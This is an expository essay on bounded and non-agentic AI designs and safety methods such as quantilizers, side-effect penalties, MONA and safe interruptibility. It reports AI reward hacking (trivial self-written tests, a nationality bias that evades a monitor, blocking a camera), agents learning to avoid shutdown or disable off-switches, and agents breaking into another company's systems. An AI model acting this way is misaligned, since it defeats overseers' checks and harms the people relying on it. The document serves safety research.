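An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a limited design. Their definition limits the system's actions to giving answers but leaves open whether it has goals.

Many writers on oracles have assumed that an oracle needs to be contained. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that people sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of "boxed" ones, which their operators isolate from the outside world. Karnofsky objected to this picture of a hostile AI that has to be confined, and presented the tool as having no motives to contain.

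In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Grace quotes an older argument by Yudkowsky that an oracle must have goals because it has to decide how to think. He argues that it has to plan what to learn and then pick a good answer from an immense number of possible ones, which would hardly happen by accident. But this shows only that some process has optimised the system. A classifier trained on log likelihood also gives answers that would be very unlikely by chance, and its training pushes it towards accuracy, whatever effects its answers have on the world. Grace makes the same reply about a program that describes the main consequences of a user's plan. Yudkowsky's argument has more force against an oracle that gathers its own information, because such an oracle chooses actions when it decides which experiments to run.

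Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats oracles as one of four types of AI system. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad and possibly long-term objectives on its own. A tool is a system that its designers did not intend to behave in a goal-directed way. The hospital group could ask an oracle how many vials to order, tell a genie to restock the shelves for June, or put a sovereign in charge of its drug supply indefinitely.

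The types overlap. An oracle may be a tool, or an agent that can act only by answering. Genies differ from sovereigns mainly in how broad their instructions are and how often they stop for new ones. Grace therefore suggests sorting systems by how goal-directed they are and how much control people keep over them. This allows for an "autonomous tool", such as a program that continually turns scientific papers into readable books without aiming for any particular result. It would run with almost no supervision but have no goal that conflicts with its owners' wishes.

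Oracles have some clear advantages for control. Bostrom points out that operators can isolate an oracle far more thoroughly than a genie, which needs access to the world to do its job, and that isolating a sovereign makes no sense. Operators can also restrict an oracle to mathematics, yes-or-no answers or probabilities. Other designs shorten the answers further or reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and operators could compare the answers of several oracles. But tight limits can make an oracle safe by making it unimportant. Arbital gives the example of a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Such a system might well be safe, but Arbital's contributors could not see how to use it to save the world.

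Bostrom sees safety trade-offs between oracles and sovereigns. An oracle could give enormous power to whoever controls it, and offers little protection if that person is foolish or malicious. A sovereign is harder for one person to hijack once it is running. Bostrom also argues that a powerful enough search by a tool might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody planned for, so an openly agent-like design could be more predictable. This is a good argument for building agents whose goals programmers can write down and inspect. It gives less support to building them from neural networks, because developers cannot yet read a network's goals from its weights.

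A question-and-answer window does not show that a system is an oracle in the safety sense. Computer scientists use "oracle" for any black box that a program can query, and Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, compares two kinds that look the same to the program. A "stationary" oracle draws its response to a question q from a fixed distribution,

r ~ D(q)

so asking again just means drawing again. An agentic oracle also has a hidden internal state h and may have access to an environment in state e, such as a set of files or a database. Each query produces both a response and a new hidden state h′:

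(r, h′) ~ Π(q, h, e)

An agentic oracle may break a goal into parts, call other models, edit files and revise its plan before it responds, without the caller seeing any of this. If a stationary oracle gives a bad response, the caller can usually just query it again, but an agentic oracle may have deleted a file that the task needed, which further queries can't fix. Wang counts a system as agentic if it either pursues goals autonomously or has access to an environment, so the label covers even a simple program that looks things up in a database.

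### AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) criticises earlier work for imagining superintelligence as a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. It proposes Comprehensive AI Services instead, in which general ability comes from a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One might translate a document, another design a pump and a third look for faults in the design. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task people wanted done.

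A service outputs the result of its task, such as a translation or a design. It may plan and search while it works, so it can be somewhat agentic during the task, but it has no goal that continues after delivery. This approach mainly restricts the scope of each system's goal-directedness, and also limits its knowledge, budget and time.

*Book Review* (2019), by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends the idea by pointing out that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were separate systems, and that nobody had a reason to write one program for both jobs. Alexander also expected each research service to solve particular problems, with people still needed to combine the results into new AI. Neither expectation has held up well. Developers now sell single models that translate, write software and answer medical questions, and models help build their successors.

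Drexler's proposal can still apply to a general model, because a service does not need a model of its own. The hospital group uses one set of weights to forecast, draft and buy. If each request starts with no memory of the others and ends when the result arrives, the group is running three services on one general model. But if training has given that model a goal that it carries into every request, separating the requests cannot remove the goal.

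A more basic objection is that services can combine into an agent, just as a pure forecaster and a short ordering script can. Suppose a hospital connects services that forecast shortages, compare suppliers and place orders, then adds a rule that restarts the cycle whenever stock falls below a target. The combined system works to keep the shelves full, although no single service does.

Drexler replies that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent maximising a utility function. Each service optimises something different, and there is no standard way to merge their objectives into one. A group of perfectly rational agents need not behave like a single rational agent. Rival firms, for example, can end up in a price war that none of them wants. People also decide how the services fit together, and can place reviews between them. Very capable services might still collude against their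 users, but Drexler argues that developers can make this hard by giving the services different training, different information and opposed tasks, so that one gains by exposing another's errors.

This reply shows that services do not have to combine into an agent, but it doesn't stop anyone from assembling them into one, as the hospital did with a single restart rule. The defence against collusion also depends on real differences between the services. If three checkers each miss a harmful design 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases when their mistakes are independent, but once in ten when they are copies of one model with the same blind spot.

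### Language models as simulators

None of these designs describes a base model very well. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a simulator. The prompt sets up a scene, and the model repeatedly predicts what is likely to come next. Characters in the text may have goals that the model doesn't share, roughly as the laws of physics determine what a wolf does without having a goal of catching the deer.

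Janus's distinction between the simulator and its characters explains some behaviour that the other labels do not. A base model can write both sides of a quarrel, which would be odd for an agent whose goal was for one side to win. It is also a poor oracle because, given a confused student's exam script, it will tend to continue with the student's next mistake, which is a better prediction than a correct answer. A base model lacks a stable goal across prompts, so it restricts the goal-directedness pillar.

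The distinction between a simulator and the characters it simulates offers limited safety, because a model that predicts well can portray a highly skilled agent with almost any aim. If a scaffold sends a simulated buyer's orders to suppliers, it makes little difference to them that the buyer is not a real person.

The description fits today's products less well than it fitted the base models of 2022. Developers go on to train models with rewards, often adding a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. The best possible outcome of that training has a simple form. For a prompt x and a continuation y,

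new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model, asked whether a drug will run short, gives a cautious answer 60% of the time and a confident one 40% of the time. If raters score the confident answer two points higher and β is 1, training multiplies its weight by about 7.4, and the model now gives it 83% of the time. With β at 0.5, the figure is 97%. The facts about the drug have not changed, and neither has the text that people write about it.

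After reward training, a language model's probabilities reflect which outputs score well, as well as which text is likely to come next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured one result of this change. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4 after reward training. This training also makes the model produce the same character, the helpful assistant, for nearly any prompt. When the rewards depend on finishing long tasks, that character becomes better at pursuing an outcome through many steps. One could still call the model a simulator that nearly always simulates the same agent, but for safety purposes such a simulator is hard to tell apart from an agent.

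### Narrow systems

Some AI systems are much more clearly non-agentic. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and outputs the predicted position of each atom, with a confidence score for each part of the structure. DeepMind trained it to match structures that scientists had already determined in the laboratory. It contains no information about its users or what they will do with a prediction. The design restricts all three pillars. The limit on intelligence is the most distinctive, since AlphaFold 2 may be better than any person at this one problem but cannot do anything else. Bostrom gives a pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle with superhuman ability.

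A narrow system can still pursue a goal, as a chess engine does. The engine is harmless because it does not model the world outside the game, including the possibility that someone could unplug it.

The absence of goals does not prevent misuse either. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes software that proposed new drug molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. When researchers at the company that used it made it reward toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The change did not make the software more agentic, and the harmful aim came entirely from its users.

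### Comparing the designs

The table includes genies and sovereigns for contrast, although neither is non-agentic.

| Design | What it outputs | What it lacks | Pillar it mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Ranked options with an explanation | Any step that carries out an option | Affordances, and goals if the display follows a fixed rule |
| Oracle | Answers | Any other way to act | Affordances |
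| Genie | Completed commands | Projects of its own between commands | None, though it pauses for instructions |
| Sovereign | Continuing action in the world | Nothing by design | None |
| AI service | The result of one limited task | A goal that outlasts the task | Goal-directedness, in scope and duration |
| Simulator (base model) | Probabilities for the next piece of text | A stable goal across prompts | Goal-directedness |
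| Narrow predictor | Predictions in one field | Knowledge outside that field | Intelligence |

The term "oracle" covers two kinds of system that could look identical in use. Suppose one developer trains an AI agent to order a pharmacy's stock, rewarding it for full shelves, then disconnects it from the suppliers and lets it only answer questions. A second developer trains a model only on the accuracy of its forecasts. Both systems now give the pharmacist a 30% chance of a shortage. The first may still have the goal of keeping the shelves full, and a forecast of 50% would serve that goal because the pharmacist would order more. Its safety depends on confinement that has to work every time, including against strategies its operators haven't thought of. If the second developer's training worked, that model has no goal that would be served by exaggerating a forecast or exploiting a gap in its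 confinement. But the developer has to establish that the training worked, and a month of accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough, because the first system could produce those too.

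## What boundedness means

The monthly cap on what the hospital group's buyer may spend is a limit on resources. Designers can also limit a system's task, affordances, time horizon or side effects, or how hard it optimises. Calling a system "bounded" without naming the limit is not very informative, because a system can be tightly limited in one of these ways and free in all the others.

### What designers can limit

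A limit on the task restricts the problems a system works on. Developers can train a system for only one problem, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2, or they can instruct a general model to deal with only one subject, such as antibiotics. The instruction is a much weaker limit, because the model still has its other knowledge and a different prompt may bring it out.

A limit on affordances restricts a system's actions. The hospital's scaffold might send orders to ten approved suppliers and reject all others. This works well where designers can list every action that matters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on safer training, give the example of an agent that manages a data centre's workload within a safe range. They doubt the approach will work for agents with general computer use, because there are usually many ways to get the same result. For example,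 an agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with blanks.

A system's resources include money, memory and computing time. Wiping its memory after each task makes long projects harder, although a system that makes purchases could leave messages for its later runs in the notes field of an order. A spending cap fails if the system can get more money elsewhere, for instance by ordering on credit.

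A time horizon limits how far ahead a system plans, or how long it keeps a goal. A limit on side effects restricts changes to the world that the task doesn't require. A limit on optimisation strength makes a system settle for a good plan instead of searching an enormous space of plans for the best one. Bengio and colleagues treat narrow knowledge, a smaller scope of action and a short planning horizon as separate ways to make an agent less dangerous, so developers could combine all three.

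Ordinary code can enforce a list of approved suppliers or a spending cap regardless of the system's goals. Nobody can write such a simple check for "no side effects" or "don't try too hard". Designers usually have to put those limits into the system's objective or its training, which makes it harder to know whether they hold.

Boundedness in this sense differs from "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for making decisions with limited information, time and ability to calculate. Every real decision-maker is boundedly rational. The models in Joo and colleagues' supply-chain simulation bought too much because they reasoned imperfectly about the typhoon warning. A cap on orders would have made them buy less. Better reasoning doesn't remove a limit of this kind. A chess engine that improves from amateur to world champion still cannot act outside the board.

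Boundedness is also independent of whether a system has goals, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Bounded | Not bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | AlphaFold 2, which predicts molecular structures and does nothing else | A predictor that takes questions on any subject, with no set limit on its knowledge or computing power |
| Agentic | A hospital buyer with approved suppliers and a monthly spending cap | An agent in charge of a hospital's drug supply indefinitely, by whatever means it chooses |

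Few real systems are unlimited in every respect, so the right-hand column describes extremes. The predictor that answers anything has no goals of its own, but a malicious user could still ask it how to make a nerve agent. Limiting the subjects it can answer questions about would reduce that risk.

### Bounded goals with unbounded behaviour

It might seem that a modest goal would make an agent behave modestly. Suppose the hospital group tells a very capable buyer to secure exactly 100 doses of a drug. The buyer's utility is 1 if the hospital has exactly 100 doses and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is simply a probability:

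EU = P(the hospital has exactly 100 doses)

When the doses arrive, the buyer is 99% sure there are 100. It could count them again, test them for counterfeits, install a second refrigerator or hire guards. If each measure halves the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability, the next adds 0.25, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero. The goal includes no penalty for spending money or effort, so the buyer has a reason to take every measure it can think of and to acquire the resources to pay for them. Bostrom makes the same point in *Superintelligence* about a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips and that can always count them again.

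The goal limits what the hospital receives, but not what the buyer does to be sure of the result. Designers can reduce this problem by penalizing effort. If each extra measure lowers the buyer's utility by 0.0001, the buyer takes six and then stops, because the seventh would add only about 0.00008. But the penalty has to apply to every resource the buyer might use. If it applies only to the hospital's money, the buyer still has a reason to use other people's money.

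Another repair is to accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of success. Simon called this "satisficing". It removes the need for extreme plans but does not rule them out, since an extreme plan also passes the threshold. *New paper* (2015), a summary of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions the worry that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

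### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed the "quantilizer" to address this problem. It starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the orders that experienced pharmacists tend to place. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one at random, with common actions more likely than rare ones. With q = 0.1, the hospital's buyer would place an order from the best tenth of pharmacists' orders. With q = 1, it would just imitate the pharmacists. As q approaches zero, it comes close to a maximiser limited to actions a pharmacist might take.

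The attraction is a guarantee that follows from a short calculation. Let T(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks the discarded actions, and an action on the borderline gets no more than its full share. So for every action,

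Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which the utility function may ignore completely. The quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. On average, the quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm as the people it learned from.

Suppose pharmacists place a disastrous order once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 places one at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000. The rate gets that high only if all the disastrous orders are in the top 1% by score. A maximiser places a disastrous order every time if that order has the highest score. The quantilizer's designers don't need to know which orders are disastrous or what kind of harm they cause, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. According to MIRI, Taylor also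 showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep expected harm this low.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one pharmacist's order in 100 were ruinous, the limit on the chance of a ruinous order would be 100% for q = 0.01. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. When a buyer quantilizes each order separately, a particular sequence of n orders can become up to 1/qⁿ times as likely as it was among pharmacists. With q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million sequence of six orders can become up to a million times as likely. The buyer might then corner the market through a series of orders that each look fairly normal. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to choosing a policy for a whole multi-step problem and represents the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward.

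A quantilizer is also unlikely to pick the most original plans. If a brilliant plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring to a pharmacist, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of picking it. Lowering q raises that limit but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey divides the true value of an action into the score that designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out. If the hidden part can only lower the value, and lowers it by k on average in the human demonstrations, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

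E[score] − k/q

Quantilizing gives the best guarantee available when the score overrates actions in this way, but either plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better one when the score may underrate an action by any amount. So a hospital would need some idea of whether its score overrates or underrates actions.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but the score rewarded it for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the maximising agent in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two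 games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. On this evidence, quantilizers avoid some of the failures of maximisers but may offer little improvement over imitating people.

### Penalties for side effects

Quantilizers limit harm without measuring it. Another approach is to measure how much an agent changes the world and make it pay for the changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version attainable utility preservation. They start from the observation that a destructive action affects many unrelated goals. Breaking an expensive machine in a factory, for example, makes it harder to produce anything that needs the machine. The designers therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and penalise it for changing its ability to achieve them. The reward for taking action a in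 situation s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the original reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is, and the division keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

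In an invented example, a buyer has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A routine order changes the values to 9.5 and 10.5, a total change of 1, so the scaled penalty is 1/20 = 0.05. An exclusive contract for most of the region's stock changes them to 4 and 18, for a scaled penalty of 14/20 = 0.70. If the original reward is 0.5 for the order and 0.8 for the contract, an agent without the penalty signs the contract. With λ = 0.67, the order scores about 0.47 and the contract 0.33, so the penalised agent places the order.

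The agent's behavior depends on the baseline, the situation with which it compares the effects of its actions. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Another option is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal. Without the robot, the vase would be gone, so under this baseline the robot has a reason to collect its reward and then throw the vase away. The formula above uses a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot incurs no penalty for leaving the vase alone once it has saved it.

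The stepwise baseline can miss effects that take time to appear. Suppose a buyer could corner the market today or tomorrow. Doing nothing today leaves the buyer almost as able to corner it, so a one-step comparison shows little difference between starting now and waiting. In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can disable its off-switch now or one step later. With the discount factor of 0.996 that they used in their experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. They avoid this problem by having the agent predict several steps ahead before comparing outcomes.

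Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid puzzles. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the puzzles, while an agent that used the full method and looked nine steps ahead got the best possible outcome in all five. Agents with other baselines behaved as the theory predicted. The one that compared everything with the starting state went out of its way to block a moving pallet. The one that compared the world with what would have happened if it had never acted saved the vase, then put it back on the conveyor belt to break. Random auxiliary goals worked well, and as few as five were enough.

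*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also supports the choice of baseline. It tested combinations of baselines and measures of change, and found that attainable utility with a stepwise baseline avoided all three bad incentives it looked for. A cruder measure, which records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, failed to distinguish large irreversible changes from small ones under any baseline.

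Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested their agent in larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. These worlds are still very simple compared with a drug market. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method requires the agent to work out the best it could do at every auxiliary goal, and provides no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

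λ is hard to set because a strong enough penalty forbids the task itself. In four of Turner and colleagues' five puzzles, the agent had to reach a goal square. Getting there ended the puzzle and made every auxiliary goal impossible, so with λ above 1 the agent never went to the square. Many useful tasks also inherently have large effects. An agent that found a way to end drug shortages would change many people's ability to achieve their goals, and a general penalty on impact would penalize that change just as it penalizes damage.

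### Short time horizons

An agent that optimizes only for the near future has little reason to gather resources for later. Researchers call such an agent myopic. In the formula for the expected reward over many steps, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, setting γ to 0 leaves only the immediate reward, r₀.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with confinement. It describes a theoretical agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its outputs and gives it rewards. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. The operator can leave with a useful answer, but opening the door ends the episode. Any effect the agent has outside the room therefore comes too late to increase that episode's reward, so the agent would gain nothing from money or power there.

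"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent sealed in a room with its operator eventually has no incentive to seek power in the outside world. The agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and early on it might wrongly conclude that they depend on events outside the room. The proof assumes that such mistaken theories take more memory to compute than the correct one, so the agent can rule them out by favouring theories that use less memory. The agent is also an idealisation that would need far too much computing power to build. And because its rewards come from the operator, it still has a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room.

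A purely myopic agent is bad at work in which early steps pay off later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that tries to keep the safety benefits of a short horizon without this drawback. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

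immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is a human's or another model's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but it learns them because the overseer expects them to work, not because they eventually led to a high reward.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score through a series of actions that its designers would not want. They prove that an agent trained with it has an incentive to control its immediate situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

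They tried the method in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way had learned to write tests that made the coding trivial. Asked for code that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned any list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received exactly the same rewards for each step, and it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

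In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used its summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers invented the data so that all the Welsh applicants deserved a loan and none of the English ones did, while the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, even though a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe English applicants more negatively, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

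The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the game when it recorded the first box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended. MONA training also stopped the cheating in an agent that already cheated every time, which shows that MONA changes the agent's incentives and does not merely keep it from discovering the trick.

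The benefit disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible and must not reward it for having worked.

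MONA also doesn't prevent bad actions that succeed in a single step. A chat model can still flatter a user, and the programming model could still write code that lists the expected answers to its tests. Overseers therefore need steps small enough to judge, and it may be hard to know how small that is for a very capable agent. The method doesn't guarantee safe behaviour over many steps either, because a model may already have longer-term aims from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They think it is probably unnecessary for current ones, partly because an agent trained this way would be unlikely to find moves like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder.

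The experiments are good evidence that a short horizon removes a specific incentive, but the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the agents that companies now build take many more. MONA also still rewards an agent for the immediate effects of its actions, so it is a weaker condition than consequence invariance, under which training never rewards a model for the effects of its answers.

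### Many bounded systems together

Limiting each system does not always limit their combined effect enough to prevent harm. Suppose 50 hospitals each use 100 vials of a drug a month, and the manufacturer makes 5,000. Each hospital has its own automated buyer, which may never order more than 200 vials. After a warning of a possible shortage, every buyer orders 200. Each order is within the limit, but together they total 10,000 vials and cause the shortage.

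The guarantee for quantilizers also weakens when many of them are used. If 10,000 quantilizers each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and their choices are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Groups may also have abilities that none of their members has. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people. If this route is possible, a developer could keep every agent below a dangerous level of ability and still create a dangerous system by running enough of them together.

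Testing each part separately would not reveal this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on checking that agentic systems work acceptably, notes that failures often arise from interactions among planners, memory, tools, users and other agents. Research on behaviour over time is especially scarce. The review classifies only 14 of the papers under that heading, compared with 105 under behavioural evaluation.

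A person or organisation that can observe the whole group has to set a limit for it. In the drug example, no hospital knows what the other 49 have ordered, but the manufacturer does and could ration its stock.

### "Bounded" in current proposals

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay called *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He says Microsoft would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works on particular problems, tends to specialise in one field and stays within limits that people set. One of the main examples is medical diagnosis. He contrasts this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

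These are mostly limits on the task and on autonomy. Suleyman does not propose removing goals, and a medical system that plans a patient's treatment might well have some. The essay gives no technical definition of the limits, so an outsider could not use it to check whether a product is bounded. Specialisation is the easiest part to test. If Microsoft built a medical system on a general model, the system would probably keep much of that model's knowledge of other fields, and its specialisation would depend on instructions and filters.

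Software engineers use the term "bounded autonomy" for something more concrete. Mirto and colleagues call for written specifications of it and constraints that apply while the agent runs. For the hospital's buyer, a specification might list approved suppliers, a maximum order and the cases in which a pharmacist has to approve a purchase. Some important requirements are hard to write this way. One example from Mirto and colleagues is "escalate appropriately", whose meaning depends on the situation and may become clear only over a long series of events.

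Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues for tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would permit powerful AI that lacks at least one of these. Aguirre's idea of a tool is broader than Karnofsky's, which leaves the user to carry out the plan. It could include a highly autonomous system that pursues a goal within its field, if that field were narrow enough.

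Aguirre also proposes legally capping computing power at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. A regulator could enforce these caps by monitoring chips and data centres, without deciding whether a system has goals. But the caps limit ability only indirectly, and they limit it less as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained at the cap could match one that would take about 240 times as much computing power to train today. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to cut the training cap by about two-thirds every year.

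## What interruptibility means

A spending cap limits the hospital group's buyer in advance. Interruptibility concerns what people can do once the buyer is running and something has gone wrong. Suppose a pharmacist notices at noon that it has ordered far too much of one drug. Four things now matter:

- whether a stop mechanism exists, such as a way to cancel the buyer's password for the suppliers' websites
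- whether the buyer resists the stop, for example by opening a second account
- whether the buyer learns to avoid later stops, perhaps by splitting its orders into sizes that pharmacists tend to overlook
- whether the pharmacist can reverse the effects by cancelling the morning's orders

A system can have some of these properties without the others. An automated purchasing system might obey every stop command but still spend the month's budget in one morning, before anyone tells it to stop. A pump with no off switch cannot resist being stopped, but nobody can stop it quickly.

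### Stop mechanisms

Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's outputs take effect only through the scaffold, so operators can stop a system by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

Stopping a system is harder when several organisations run parts of it. A developer may control the model, a hospital the scaffold and a cloud company the computers, and if one of them stops its part, activity may continue elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own computers but could not switch off the agents.

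A stop mechanism is also useless if nobody uses it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The opposite failure occurs when someone with no right to stop a system does so. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's.

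### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system can learn to avoid interruptions without knowing what an off switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which its owners prefer. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

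An agent can also learn to seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, notes that an agent expecting negative rewards could do better by getting itself switched off. A good design should therefore give the agent no reason to seek or avoid interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate "interruption policy", such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite any interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, explains that this is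 a stronger property than being interruptible, because developers can add an interruption policy to any agent, but doing so may change what it learns.

Whether an agent has the property depends on a detail of its learning algorithm. Many algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target. In Q-learning, the target is

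r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the new situation and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. In Sarsa, a similar algorithm, the target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the warehouse robot has gone outside and a person shuts it down. Q-learning estimates the value of the trip from the best action the robot could have taken outside, carrying a box, so the shutdown does not lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, shutting down, so each shutdown lowers its estimate of the value of going outside.

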